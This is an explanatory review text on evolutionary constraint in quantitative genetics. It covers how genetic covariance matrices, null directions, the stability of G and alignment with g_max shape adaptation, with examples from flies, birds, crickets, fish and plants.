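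They also collected exceptions. Zinc from coated electricity pylons contaminates the soil underneath, and one grass species has evolved zinc tolerance under some pylons but not others. Around the pylons where tolerance had evolved, researchers also found tolerant plants that were too far away to have inherited it from those underneath. They found no such plants around the other pylons. In another case, groups of bacteria adapted to 32, 37 or 42 °C over 2,000 generations, but every group could still live only between 19 and 42 °C.

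A population can also have variance in every trait and still have none for a particular combination of traits.

### How a combination of traits can lack variation

In the invented birds, wing length and body mass each had a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. If we raise the covariance to 1, Lande's equation becomes

Δwing = β₁ + β₂

Δmass = β₁ + β₂

Each trait still responds when selection acts on it alone, but the two always change by the same amount. Selection for longer wings and lighter bodies, β = (1, −1), changes neither. The eigenvalues of G are now 2 and 0. A matrix with a zero eigenvalue is singular, and the directions with no variance make up its null space.

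In the earlier example, the population eventually reached the optimum after the best wing length jumped by 10 units. If the covariance is 1 instead, the birds evolve wings that are 5 units longer and bodies that are 5 units heavier, and then stop. Selection still favours longer wings and lighter bodies, but there is no genetic variance in that direction. This is an absolute constraint, so an optimality model would predict the wrong end point no matter how long the population had to adapt.

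With more than two traits, a population can lack genetic variance in some direction even if no two traits are perfectly correlated. Suppose three traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of −0.5. The variance of their sum is 3 − 3 = 0, so selection to increase all three at once produces no response. A population could have a G matrix like this if each animal divided a fixed amount of food among eggs, growth and fat. With ten traits, correlations of only about −0.11 between every pair have the same effect. The animal geneticist Gordon Dickerson argued in 1955 that every component of productivity could be heritable while total productivity could not respond to selection. A researcher who checked the traits one at a time, or even in pairs, could easily miss the constraint.

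### Counting the directions

The rank of a population's G matrix is the number of independent directions in which the population has genetic variance. A population with 20 measured traits and a G matrix of rank 17 has three independent directions in which it can't evolve. However, researchers have to estimate G from a limited number of families. Because the first eigenvector is the direction with the most variance in the sample, chance tends to inflate the estimate of its variance. The last eigenvector is the direction with the least, so its variance tends to be underestimated.

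Random-matrix theory, the mathematics of tables filled with random numbers, gives the size of this effect. If p uncorrelated traits each have a variance of 1, and a researcher measures them in n individuals, the estimated eigenvalues will spread over roughly the range

(1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))²

If 20 uncorrelated traits all have a true variance of 1, the variances estimated from 180 individuals will range from about 0.44 to 1.78 across directions. The best direction will appear to have four times as much variance as the worst, even though they are equal. Genetic variances are harder to estimate than these ordinary variances because researchers calculate them by subtracting one variance from another, so the smallest estimates can even be negative.

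*Transcription network construction for large-scale microarray datasets using a high-performance computing approach* applies this idea to gene activity in liver cancer, treating only eigenvalues outside the random range as real signals. It also cites evidence that larger samples move more eigenvalues out of that range, so a value inside it may still reflect a real signal. Jacqueline Sztepanacz and Mark Blows adapted the approach to genetic eigenvalues in 2017.

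Researchers can also shuffle their data to see what chance alone would produce. *Maintenance of quantitative genetic variance in complex, multitrait phenotypes* (2022) describes doing this for two species of fruit fly, with 3,385 traits but only 60 samples. The shuffling removed any true genetic covariance between traits, yet the analysis still found trait combinations that seemed significantly heritable.

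A factor-analytic model describes G with as few dimensions as possible. The researcher fits one dimension, then two, and so on, checking whether each extra dimension improves the fit by more than chance would. *Using inbreeding to test the contribution of non-additive genetic effects* (2023) did this for 11 measurements of wing size and shape in the Australian fly *Drosophila serrata*. The eleventh dimension improved the fit with a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first dimension held 34% of the genetic variance, and each of the last four held less than 1%. Because these models favor fewer dimensions, they tend to leave out directions that have only a little variance.

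None of these methods can show that a variance is exactly zero, because any experiment could miss a variance that is small enough. A researcher can show only that the variance is probably below some value. Biologists therefore speak of nearly null directions, in which the variance is so low that the population can hardly evolve.

The genetic variance in any direction can't exceed the total variance, which is much easier to estimate. A direction with little total variance must therefore have little genetic variance, but one with a lot of total variance may have little too. *Phenotypic covariance structure and its divergence for acoustic mate attraction signals* reports variation in all seven dimensions of male song in three of four cricket species, and concludes that there is minimal potential for constraint. But some of that variation could come from differences in food or temperature, which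 offspring don't inherit.

### Fly wings with variation in every direction

The best evidence against absolute constraints comes from Mezey and Houle (2005), in *The Dimensionality of Genetic Variation for Wing Shape in Drosophila melanogaster*. They measured the wings of 16,615 fruit fly offspring from 790 families. A computer located 12 points on each wing, giving 24 coordinates. Adjusting for position, angle and size removed four dimensions, leaving 20 for shape.

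To allow for sampling error, Mezey and Houle used a bootstrap. They repeatedly resampled their data at random, estimated G again each time, and counted a direction only if its variance was positive in at least 95% of the resampled datasets. Their best estimate of the rank of G was 20 out of 20 in both sexes, and the cautious bootstrap estimate was 17 for females and 18 for males.

In tests on simulated flies with ten traits, the method found the tenth direction in 21 of 23 simulated experiments when that direction held 0.14% of the variance, but in only 2 of 26 when it held 0.04%. In the real females, the variance fell by about 29% from each direction to the next, which would leave about 0.04% for the twentieth. The three directions that the bootstrap could not confirm may therefore have had variance that the experiment was too small to detect.

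Other methods did much worse on simulated data. One found variation in every direction even when some had none. Another generally found fewer than 10 dimensions when there were 20. Mark Kirkpatrick and David Lofsvold had used that method in 1992 to conclude that mice, chickens and sheep could not evolve some patterns of growth, and Mezey and Houle's simulations cast doubt on how many of those patterns were impossible.

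Mezey and Houle concluded that no wing shape was out of reach, so selection must explain why wings vary so little across the fruit fly family. They excluded the few flies with extra or missing veins, so their conclusion applies only to shapes fairly close to a normal wing. The variation was spread very unevenly across dimensions. Kirkpatrick later proposed measuring the effective number of dimensions as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. If the variance fell at exactly the rates that Mezey and Houle report, this number would be about 3.4 for females and 3.9 for males, against a maximum of 20. Kirkpatrick found values between 1 and 2 in a survey of several other datasets.

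### Fly pheromones with very little in some directions

Male *D. serrata* have a waxy coating of hydrocarbons, and females choose mates partly by the blend of hydrocarbons in it. In 2004, Mark Blows, Stephen Chenoweth and Emma Hine reported that more than 99% of the genetic variance in the blend lay about 75 degrees away from the direction that females preferred. Each hydrocarbon was heritable, but the combination that would have made males most attractive had very little genetic variance.

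Selection itself may have caused this. If females prefer the same blend for many generations, alleles that move males towards it become universal and stop contributing variance, while alleles that move the blend in other directions remain. This would explain how traits under strong selection can each keep plenty of variance. Teplitsky and colleagues suggest that the same process may have reduced the variance in their birds' direction of selection, but caution that biologists still disagree about whether selection in nature stays steady enough for this to happen.

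In *Evolutionary Constraints in High-Dimensional Trait Sets*, Hine, McGuigan and Blows (2014) tested directly whether low variance stops evolution. They estimated the eight eigenvectors of G for eight traits in *D. serrata*, then selected for each eigenvector separately in three replicate populations, breeding from the top half of the flies for six generations.

All 15 fly populations selected along the first five eigenvectors responded, but only four of the nine selected along the last three, where genetic variance was lowest, did. Because at least one population responded in every direction, Hine, McGuigan and Blows rejected the idea that any direction had no genetic variance. They concluded that a nearly null space, a set of directions with very little genetic variance, did limit evolution.

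Six generations is a short test, though. Breeding from the top half puts the parents about 0.8 standard deviations above the population average. Over six generations, this would move a combination of traits by 2.4 standard deviations if its heritability were 0.5, but by only 0.1 if its heritability were 0.02. The five populations that failed to respond may have been evolving too slowly to distinguish from the chance fluctuations of a laboratory population.

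The choice of traits also affects how much constraint researchers find. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* (2014) found relatively modest constraint in wild red deer on the Scottish island of Rum. It notes that studies reporting stronger constraint have tended to choose traits likely to be closely correlated, such as the hydrocarbons of fruit flies. A fly probably makes several of these hydrocarbons with the same enzymes, so a mutation that changes one is likely to change others.

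The results for wings and pheromones therefore conflict less than they first seem to. Both kinds of trait have some variance in nearly every direction researchers have been able to test, but very little in some. Whether that small amount counts as a constraint depends on how long the population has to adapt.

### How little variation is too little?

A population that adapts too slowly may die out first. Gomulkiewicz and Houle (2009), in *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution*, used this to calculate how much genetic variance a population needs. In the simplest case, the optimum moves by v units every generation and the population trails it by the constant gap described earlier, wv/λ, where w is the width term and λ the genetic variance in that direction. Mean fitness at a distance d from the optimum is

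F × exp(−d²/2w)

where F is the number of times the population multiplies each generation when its average is at the optimum. The population shrinks if this falls below 1. Putting in the gap and solving for the variance gives the smallest amount that will keep the population going:

λ_min = v × √(w / (2 ln F))

For the invented birds, w was 50, v was 0.01, and the variance across g_max was 0.1. If the birds could multiply by 1.5 each generation at their optimum, they would need a variance of only 0.08 to survive, so they would survive. If they could multiply by only 1.2, they would need 0.12 and would go extinct. The two populations are genetically the same, but the second cannot evolve in that direction without going extinct. Gomulkiewicz and Houle define the nearly null space as the set of directions in which the variance is too low for the population to survive the change.

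They also applied the formula to typical values from published studies of selection, measuring traits in phenotypic standard deviations. When the optimum moves by 0.1 standard deviations a generation, a population that slightly more than doubles at its optimum needs a heritability of about 0.21 to survive. A population that grows by only 5% needs about 0.81. If the optimum moves by about 0.5 standard deviations a generation, the faster-growing population will die out even if its heritability is 1.

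Traits related to fitness have an average heritability of 0.2 to 0.3, but almost 20% of the estimates are below 0.1. In painted turtles, nest temperature determines the sex of the young, and the temperature at which the sex switches has a heritability of about 0.1. Gomulkiewicz and Houle cite a prediction that this heritability is too low to maintain a workable sex ratio as the climate warms.

These calculations assume that crowding doesn't affect growth, so they fit shrinking or newly founded populations better than ones that fill their habitat. Gomulkiewicz and Houle expect most of their other simplifications to make the limits look milder than they are. For instance, the calculations ignore chance events in small populations and the loss of genetic variance as populations shrink.

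*Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* (2025) shows that chance can drive a population extinct after a sudden environmental change even if it is adapting. The model starts with 200 plants, whose average fitness falls to 0.88 when early snowmelt becomes permanent. Without evolution, fewer than two plants would remain by the 38th generation. When the researchers let the plants evolve smaller leaves for their weight, with a heritability of 0.10 and the strongest selection they had observed, the population fell to about 20 plants before recovering. With random variation in survival and reproduction added, four of ten populations went extinct within 75 generations. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (2025), a review of such models, notes that the chance of rescue also depends on how the genetic variance is distributed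 among loci.

Behavioural ecologists are unlikely to see a demographic limit in the field, because populations that reached one have gone extinct. Gomulkiewicz and Houle point out that a living population can't have experienced the selection their limits describe. An absolute constraint, by contrast, can keep a surviving population below its optimum for as long as the genetic variance is missing.

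### Rainforest flies

*Drosophila birchii* lives only in patches of rainforest along the east coast of Australia, and it dies quickly in dry air. In 2003, Ary Hoffmann and colleagues took the most resistant population they could find and selected it intensely for survival in dry conditions. After 30 generations it had not improved at all. A comparison of parents and offspring also found no significant additive variance in resistance.

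The flies' body measurements were heritable and their DNA was highly variable, so they did not lack genetic variation in general. Other fruit flies respond well to the same kind of selection. *Desiccation resistance* describes a laboratory stock of *D. melanogaster* that produced a resistant strain after one generation. The strain's resistance then increased rapidly and persisted for dozens of generations after selection stopped. That paper and *Transcriptional Control of Quality Differences in the Lipid-Based Cuticle Barrier* both link resistance to the hydrocarbons that coat a fly's body. The second attributes the difference in resistance between *D. birchii* and its close relative *D. serrata* to the composition of this coating.

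In 2014, Belinda van Heerwaarden and Carla Sgrò selected for resistance to dry air at 35% relative humidity, and both *D. birchii* and another rainforest species evolved greater resistance. *D. birchii* had seemed to be a clear example of a species that could not adapt to a drier climate, but Hoffmann and colleagues had tested the flies at a relative humidity below 10%. The flies are likely to face conditions closer to 35% in the coming decades.

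Survival at 10% humidity and survival at 35% are best treated as two traits, since an allele that helps in moderately dry air may be useless in extremely dry air. The first experiment found little or no variance in one of them, which is weak evidence about the other. Likewise, a G matrix estimated in conditions the population doesn't normally meet may not describe its genetic variance in the conditions it does.

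## Do genetic correlations last long enough to matter?

The invented birds, with their genetic correlation of 0.9, needed about 500 generations to cover most of the distance to an optimum that lay across g_max, assuming a constant G. But Lande's equation predicts only one generation at a time, and G can change between generations. If the correlation weakened after 50 generations, the birds would get there much sooner. A genetic correlation can keep a population off its optimum for a long time only if G keeps roughly the same shape.

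### What changes a G matrix

A locus contributes 2pqab to the covariance between two traits, so G changes whenever allele frequencies change. In the example from the discussion of pleiotropy, one gene adds 1 to both wing length and mass, and another adds 1 to wing length and subtracts 1 from mass. When all the alleles are equally common, the genetic correlation is zero. If one allele of the second gene rises to a frequency of 0.9, that gene's contribution to each trait's variance falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and the genetic correlation becomes 0.47, even though the effects of both genes haven't changed.

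Either selection or genetic drift, the chance variation in which individuals leave offspring, could cause that rise. On average, drift removes 1/(2Nₑ) of the additive genetic variance each generation, where Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate. With an Nₑ of 342, a population loses about 14% of its variance in 100 generations if nothing replaces it. Averaged over many populations, this loss shrinks G without altering its shape. In any one population, some loci lose more variation than others, so G also changes orientation. According to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*, mutation and drift alone will reorient G unpredictably within tens to hundreds of generations.

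Migration can act faster. Suppose that a tenth of the breeding adults in one generation come from a population with the same G, but with wings three units longer and bodies three units lighter. If everyone mates at random, the genetic correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.35 among the young, because the immigrants bring in long wings and light bodies together. Most of this change is due to linkage disequilibrium, which recombination halves every generation if the loci are on different chromosomes.

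Correlations due to pleiotropy last longer than those due to linkage. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* describes simulations that ran for 50,000 generations, in which loci affecting both traits maintained a higher genetic correlation than pairs of neighbouring loci that each affected one trait. The neighbouring pairs matched them only when mutation rates were high.

Selection can also maintain a correlation by favouring particular combinations of traits, which biologists call correlational selection. In 1992, Edmund Brodie reported an example in garter snakes. Striped snakes survived better if they fled in a straight line, and blotched snakes if they kept reversing direction. Selection of this kind removes mismatched combinations, and Brodie found that colour pattern and escape behaviour were genetically correlated.

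### When G keeps its direction

These processes all act at once, and no one has derived a general equation for their combined effect, so biologists simulate it. In *Stability of the G-matrix in a population experiencing pleiotropic mutation*, Jones, Arnold and Bürger (2003) simulated populations under selection towards a fixed optimum, with two traits and 50 unlinked loci that each affected both traits. They varied the correlation between a mutation's effects on the two traits (the mutational correlation) and the strength of correlational selection, also expressed as a correlation.

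Each population evolved for 10,000 generations to settle down. Jones and colleagues then measured G in every generation for another 2,000, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives the average angle through which g_max turned in a single generation:

| Correlation in selection | Correlation in mutation | Nₑ = 342 | Nₑ = 2,731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.1° | 7.6° |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.5° | 1.2° |
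| 0 | 0.5 | 3.6° | 1.7° |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.3° | 0.6° |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7° | 0.3° |

With no correlation of either kind, the direction of g_max varied widely. It sometimes stayed roughly the same for hundreds of generations and then changed. These changes matter less because the smaller eigenvalue averaged 0.63 of the larger one, and a nearly round G matrix barely constrains evolution, whatever the direction of its longest axis.

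The simulations in the last row resemble the invented birds, with a genetic correlation of about 0.9 and the same eigenvalue ratio, 0.05. Jones and colleagues point out that the long, narrow matrices that constrain evolution most are also the most stable. Still, if the birds' g_max turned by even 10 degrees, the variance in the original direction of least variation would rise from 0.1 to 0.15, and evolution in that direction would be 50% faster.

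Correlated mutation keeps G narrow because it adds little variation across g_max. In the simulations, mutation added 0.001 to each trait's genetic variance per generation. If mutations had uncorrelated effects on the birds' wings and mass, mutation at this rate would double the variance across g_max in 100 generations, ignoring losses to selection and drift. With a mutational correlation of 0.9, doubling it would take 1,000 generations, twice as long as the birds need to cover most of the distance to the optimum.

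Jones and colleagues concluded that correlated mutation stabilises g_max much more than correlational selection does. In the smallest population, g_max turned 4.3 degrees a generation with a correlation of 0.9 in selection alone, but 0.9 degrees with the same correlation in mutation alone. The difference was much smaller in the largest population, where correlational selection of 0.75 stabilised g_max slightly better than a mutational correlation of 0.5.

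*How does the strength of selection influence genetic correlations?* offers a formula that helps to explain this:

κ = V_s / [(4Nₑ)² μ V_α]

V_s is the width of the fitness peak, μ is the mutation rate per locus, and V_α is the variance of mutational effects. When κ is large, drift overwhelms weak selection, and genetic correlations come to resemble mutational ones. Jones and colleagues' values give a κ of about 2.7 in the smallest population and 0.04 in the largest. The formula assumes that mutations have very small effects, which is only roughly true of the simulations, but it suggests that selection has more influence on G in large populations.

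A moving optimum need not undermine these results. In Jones, Arnold and Burger (2004), *Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix on a Landscape*, steady selection in one direction sometimes made G more stable. The 2003 simulations left out dominance, linkage, and interactions between loci. Their results also depend on mutational correlations, which researchers had seldom estimated in real organisms. Jones and colleagues expected G to be very stable for traits that the same mutations affect, such as the sizes of left and right limbs, and unstable for components of fitness, which include clutch size.

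### Comparing two matrices

To test these expectations, researchers estimate G in several populations and compare the estimates. In one method, random skewers, they apply the same random selection gradients to two of the matrices and measure how closely the predicted responses align. A score of 1 means the responses always point in the same direction.

Two populations can have a fairly high average score and still respond to some kinds of selection at very different rates. Comparing the invented birds with a population that has the same variances but no genetic correlation gives an average score of about 0.75. Yet selection for longer wings and lighter bodies would work ten times as fast in the population without the correlation.

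Another method takes the few directions that hold most of the genetic variance in each population and measures how much the subspaces they define overlap. Two populations can share a subspace even if their axes of greatest genetic variance point in different directions within it. A third method, the covariance tensor, identifies which variances and covariances differ most among populations and which combinations of traits account for those differences.

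Mezey and Houle (2003) describe an older, stepwise method for comparing matrices. Its possible results range from no similarity, through one or more shared eigenvectors, to proportional matrices and then equal ones. They argue that we should expect shared eigenvectors only if the possible effects of pleiotropic alleles are considerably constrained.

Some researchers compare G matrices only by the consequence that interests them, such as the predicted response to selection. In *Introduced populations of ragweed show as much evolutionary potential as native populations*, the researchers applied one pattern of selection, measured in the field, to each population's G and checked whether the ranges of plausible responses overlapped.

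Tests like these usually start from the assumption that the matrices are the same, so small studies tend to find no difference even when one exists. If the true genetic correlation were 0.4 in one population and 0.7 in another, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.15, as the estimate for butterfly eyespot colour did, a standard test would detect the difference only 29% of the time. A researcher who treated a failure to detect it as evidence of a stable G would be wrong the other 71% of the time.

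Raw similarity scores have the opposite bias, understating how alike populations are, because sampling error makes even two estimates of the same matrix differ. A convincing claim of stability therefore needs narrow intervals or a comparison with the score expected from two samples of a single population.

### Populations and species

By 2002, comparing G matrices had become its own field, which Scott Steppan, Patrick Phillips and David Houle reviewed that year under the name comparative quantitative genetics. Jones and colleagues cite seven studies that found equal matrices across populations of the same species, including Brodie's work on the antipredator traits of garter snakes. Other studies found differences, most obviously between species or genera.

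Later summaries also describe G as fairly stable. Arnold, Bürger and colleagues, in *Understanding the Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix*, note that some features of the matrix are often remarkably constant. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance*, a study of eucalyptus trees, describes G as relatively stable among populations and closely related species. Many comparisons have little statistical power, so "no difference detected" would be a safer description of some of these cases.

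#### Field crickets

Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020), in *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, compared the behaviour of field crickets from four places in California, Arizona and New Mexico, some of them more than 1,500 km apart. They collected about 50 females from each place, bred their descendants in the laboratory, and tested 946 crickets over three generations. They took seven measurements from three tests, which recorded how long a cricket took to leave a shelter, how it explored an empty arena, and how it moved on paper soaked in diluted gecko droppings.

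Three dimensions held more than 90% of the genetic variation, and the researchers concluded that all four populations shared them because they found little evidence of any difference, from an average of fewer than 240 crickets per population. The populations' longest axes of genetic variation (g_max) matched less well. The correlation between two populations' g_max, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.89 for one pair, 0.77 for another, and between 0.23 and 0.59 for the other four. No correlation involving Las Cruces was above 0.38.

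The agreement may also be a result of the units of measurement. In the published figures, three of the seven measurements (the time to leave the shelter and the distances moved in the two arenas) make up more than 99% of each shared dimension. Most of the others were logarithms, or counts modelled on a logarithmic scale. If the three measurements had the largest variances because of their units, any set of cricket populations would appear to share the same three dimensions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about seven behaviours than it first appears.

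Royauté and colleagues also checked whether the correlations survived random mating, the test that Conner used on wild radish. The average strength of the genetic correlations was 0.36 in the second laboratory generation and 0.38 in the third. If linkage disequilibrium between distant loci had caused the correlations, the average would have fallen to about 0.18. They had no replicate lines and only 163 crickets in the last generation, so they describe this result as inconclusive by itself.

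#### Longer and shorter spans

Some similarities between species' G matrices may be very old. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* reports that the G matrices for wings align substantially between fruit flies and sepsid flies, whose lineages separated about 64 million years ago. Royauté and colleagues also cite McGlothlin and colleagues (2018), who found that genetic correlations among body measurements shaped how *Anolis* lizard species diverged. Whether species tend to diverge in the directions with the most genetic variation is a separate question.

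G can also change within a single experiment. *Rapid evolutionary responses of life history traits to different experimentally-induced pollutions* found very rapid changes in the G of nematodes moved to polluted environments. The white campion correlation that selection almost eliminated is another example.

Changes also occur in the wild. *Divergence in evolutionary potential of life history traits among wild populations* links differences in climate to differences in populations' capacity to evolve. Both this study and the nematode study involved life-history traits, whose matrices Jones and colleagues had expected to be unstable. A behavioural ecologist should therefore be more cautious about extrapolating a genetic correlation between clutch size and lifespan than one between two parts of a wing.

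### Constraint, or a record of past selection?

Even a perfectly stable G has two possible explanations. Development may link the traits so tightly that mutation rarely produces other combinations, or selection may have favoured the same combinations for so long that it has shaped G to match.

Milocco and Uller (2026), in *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution*, show how development could do this. They treat development as a process governed by parameters, such as the rate at which a signalling molecule spreads through tissue. A parameter's sensitivity vector, s, lists how much each trait changes when the parameter changes slightly. If a locus affects one parameter and its alleles have small effects, its contribution to G is

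Gᵢ = σᵢ² s sᵀ

Here σᵢ² is the variance in the parameter caused by the locus, and s sᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in s. Allele frequencies affect only σᵢ², so they change how much variation the locus contributes but not its direction, which is set by development.

Suppose that the second gene in the earlier example instead adds 1 to wing length and 0.5 to mass, so that both genes push the traits in similar directions. The genetic correlation is then 0.95 when all the alleles are equally common, and it rises only to 0.97 when one allele of the second gene reaches a frequency of 0.9. In the earlier example, the same change in frequency raised the correlation from 0 to 0.47.

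Milocco and Uller looked for this kind of alignment in a computer model of a growing tooth. They altered eight developmental parameters and recorded the positions of two cusps. The resulting sensitivity vectors were much closer together than random directions. Four of the parameters controlled the same signalling process, so we might expect them to have similar effects, as they did. Three others also had similar effects, although they had no obvious connection. If real development often works like this, G could keep its direction while allele frequencies change.

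The other explanation is correlational selection. *Genetic integration of behavioural and endocrine components of the stress response* studied guppies descended from wild fish in Trinidad, using behavioural records from 1,384 fish and hormone measurements from 629. Behaviour under stress and levels of the stress hormone cortisol varied together along g_max. The researchers had predicted this because selection should favour fish whose behaviour and physiology work together. But development could also produce the pattern, since a single hormonal system may affect many behaviours. Measuring G in one population can't distinguish between the two explanations.

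Royauté and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by arguing that cricket populations so far apart, with different climates, predators and parasites, were unlikely to have experienced the same selection. The populations closest together were also not the most alike. Their random-mating test is less helpful here, because the correlation would also persist through random mating if selection had changed the frequencies of pleiotropic alleles. They acknowledge that both explanations may be partly true.

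A better test would measure the variation that mutation produces before selection acts on it. Researchers can do this by letting mutations accumulate in many small, inbred lines, where selection is weak. According to the fly wing study, a similar G in two species doesn't prove that they have similar mutations, because strong, steady selection could keep G the same while the mutations changed. The study describes measuring mutation directly in distantly related species as an important goal.

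The two explanations predict the same response over the next few generations, since the response depends on G whatever produced it. After the environment changes, however, a G that selection has shaped should gradually adjust to the new pattern of selection, weakening the constraint, whereas a G that reflects development would continue to slow the population's adaptation until the developmental system itself evolved.

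### When genes and traits are not proportional

Lande's equation relies on average allele effects, which can change as a population evolves. Suppose a growth signal x gives a bird a wing length of x and a mass of 2x − x², in arbitrary units. When x is 0.5, an allele that raises x by 0.01 adds about 0.01 to both traits. When x is 1.5, the same allele adds 0.01 to wing length and subtracts about 0.01 from mass. The genetic correlation caused by this allele changes from positive to negative, even if the allele's frequency stays the same.

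Starting from x = 0.5, an increase of 1 in wing length would take mass from 0.75 up to 1 and back to 0.75. A biologist who measured G at the start would predict that mass would increase by 1. That prediction is accurate for the first few small steps and gets worse as the population moves further.

Lisandro Milocco and Isaac Salazar-Ciudad used the tooth model to argue that this is a serious problem. According to Milocco and Uller, that work showed that the breeder's equation can fail to predict even short-term evolution when the relationship between genes and traits is nonlinear. If a population is variable enough, its members already lie on different parts of the curve relating genes to traits, so a single average effect describes none of them well.

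The equation can still work in nonlinear systems. Milocco and Uller also simulated one generation of selection in a simpler model of two genes that regulate each other. The response calculated from G pointed in nearly the same direction as the simulated response. Their derivation shows that the directions are close because curvature has little effect when each allele changes development only slightly.

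The field mustard and nematode experiments described earlier also support predictions from G. But *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* tested these predictions in field mustard over only three generations of artificial selection and 11 of selection by pollinators. The invented birds needed 500 generations, so the mustard results provide little evidence about whether a correlation would last that long.

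## Do species differ most in the directions where genetic variation is greatest?

Few laboratories can select animals for the 500 generations that the hypothetical birds needed, but related species have been evolving apart for far longer. If genetic correlations still matter after that long, a species should differ from its relatives mainly along g_max, the combination of traits with the most additive genetic variance.

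Biologists test this by drawing a line between the average traits of two species and measuring its angle to g_max. Suppose one population of the invented birds stays at the old optimum while the best wing length for another jumps by 10 units. After 80 generations, the line between them lies only 9 degrees from g_max, because the second population has mostly become larger overall. The angle grows to 32 degrees after 500 generations and almost 45 degrees, the direction of the new optimum, after 2,000. In old species, the angle depends only on what selection favours. If optima lie in random directions, the average angle should rise to the value expected by chance, which is 45 degrees for two traits and about 68 for five.

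### Schluter's test

Schluter (1996), in *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance*, measured these angles in five groups of vertebrates. He estimated G for a threespine stickleback (a small fish) from Enos Lake on Vancouver Island by rearing young from 67 families and measuring five traits linked to feeding: body length, body depth, mouth width, and the number and length of the gill rakers, comb-like structures that trap food. For the other groups he took G from published studies.

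| Group | Species with a measured G | Compared with | Traits | Angle between g_max and the longest axis of observed variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticklebacks | Enos Lake open-water species | Populations across coastal British Columbia | 5 | 16° |
| Galápagos finches | Medium ground finch | 10 species | 5 | 5° |
| Sparrows | Song sparrow | 9 species | 5 | 35° |
| Flycatchers | Collared flycatcher | Pied flycatcher | 7 | 26° |
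| Mice | Two *Peromyscus* species | Each other, and two subspecies of one | 15 | 18° |

For the flycatchers and mice, he averaged over every possible set of five traits.

In the sticklebacks, g_max accounted for 71% of the genetic variance. This axis ran from slender fish with narrow mouths and many long gill rakers to deep-bodied fish with wide mouths and few short ones. The populations differed along nearly the same axis, 18 degrees from g_max. Across all 23 comparisons, the angle between g_max and the direction of divergence averaged 35 degrees, about half the angle expected by chance.

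The evidence that the angle grows with time was weaker. The closest relatives mostly had the smallest angles, but the overall trend was not significant (p = 0.13). The oldest species in the sample had separated roughly four million years ago, and Schluter concluded that the bias towards g_max lasts at least that long. He also found that species differed less when the angle was large. The two flycatchers, for example, had diverged very little, and in a direction almost unrelated to g_max.

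The longest axis of phenotypic variation was on average 36 degrees from the direction of divergence, and predicted that direction almost as well as g_max did. Cheverud's conjecture was therefore good enough for predicting divergence, even though this axis and g_max were 35 degrees apart in the sparrows.

### Forty million years of fly wings

Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, compared three kinds of variation in wing size and 20 aspects of wing shape. They estimated M, the variance that new mutations add each generation, from 12,075 wings of two inbred strains of *Drosophila melanogaster*. They estimated G from 17,323 wings in the experiment that Mezey and Houle had used to look for missing dimensions. They estimated R, the rate at which variance among species builds up, from the wings of more than 100 species and a family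 tree going back about 40 million years.

They then took many directions of shape change and plotted the logarithm of one kind of variance against the logarithm of another. The slope of the plot is the scaling exponent. An exponent of 1 means that a direction with ten times as much mutational variance has evolved ten times as much variance among species. For R against M, the exponent was 1.02, and M explained 92% of the differences between directions. For R against G, the exponent was 1.18, and G explained 91%. M was measured here in flies with two copies of each mutation. In flies with one copy, the experiment detected variance in fewer directions, the exponent for R against M was 0.78, and M explained 67%.

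The wings had nevertheless evolved very slowly. If fruit flies have ten generations a year, the rate was less than a ten-thousandth of what mutation and drift would produce without selection. A million years of evolution created as much variance among species as 187 generations of mutation create within a species. The typical change in a million years was 0.7 genetic standard deviations, whereas breeders who select on wing shape can shift it by several standard deviations in tens of generations.

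Similar patterns appear elsewhere. *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* reports that the wing shapes that development tends to produce in the sepsid fly *Sepsis punctum* predict M and G in *D. melanogaster* and account for 38% of the variation among directions in how far fruit fly species have diverged. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the comparison to more than 900 kinds of fly and 185 million years. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* cites a matching result for nematode embryo size over 100 million years.

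### Plants, fossils and field records

Wing shape might be unusual, so other researchers have combined data on many traits. In *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations*, Opedal, Armbruster and colleagues (2022) compiled 2,666 trait averages from 314 populations of 33 plant species. In the 26 species with enough data, a trait with 10% more evolvability had 9.8% more variance among populations. Across all the systems with suitable data, 81% of populations had diverged in a direction of above-average evolvability, compared with roughly half expected by chance.

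Some of this could come from plasticity, the direct effect of the environment on a trait, because traits with more genetic variation also tend to respond more to their surroundings. Before correction for measurement error, the slope was 1.16 for plants measured in the field and 0.62 for plants measured in greenhouses. The difference between settings had little statistical support, but the greenhouse figure is the safer guide to genetic divergence.

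In the largest test, *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024) found that divergence among populations, and to a lesser extent among species, increases with evolvability. They used 2,011 population averages and 676 species averages from living species, and 589 time series from 150 fossil lineages, with gaps between fossil samples of ten years to 7.6 million years. Fossils have no pedigrees, so they estimated fossil evolvability by multiplying the observed variance within each sample by 0.33, a typical heritability in their data on living species.

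Evolvability explained 30% of the differences in divergence among populations, 12% among species and 37% in the fossils. A 1% increase in evolvability was associated with increases in divergence of 0.46%, 0.36% and 0.42%. These slopes look half as steep as the plant slope because they are based on the size of the change, while the plant study used its variance, which grows with the square of the size. On the variance scale, they double to 0.92, 0.72 and 0.84, close to the exponents for fly wings.

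A population's average is harder to estimate when individuals vary more, so sampling error alone could make variable traits seem to have diverged further. Holstad and colleagues corrected for this where the data allowed, and the results barely changed. Each fossil sample may also mix animals that lived thousands of years apart, which would inflate its variance. Under a worst-case assumption about this mixing, the slope relating variation to divergence from one sample to the next fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

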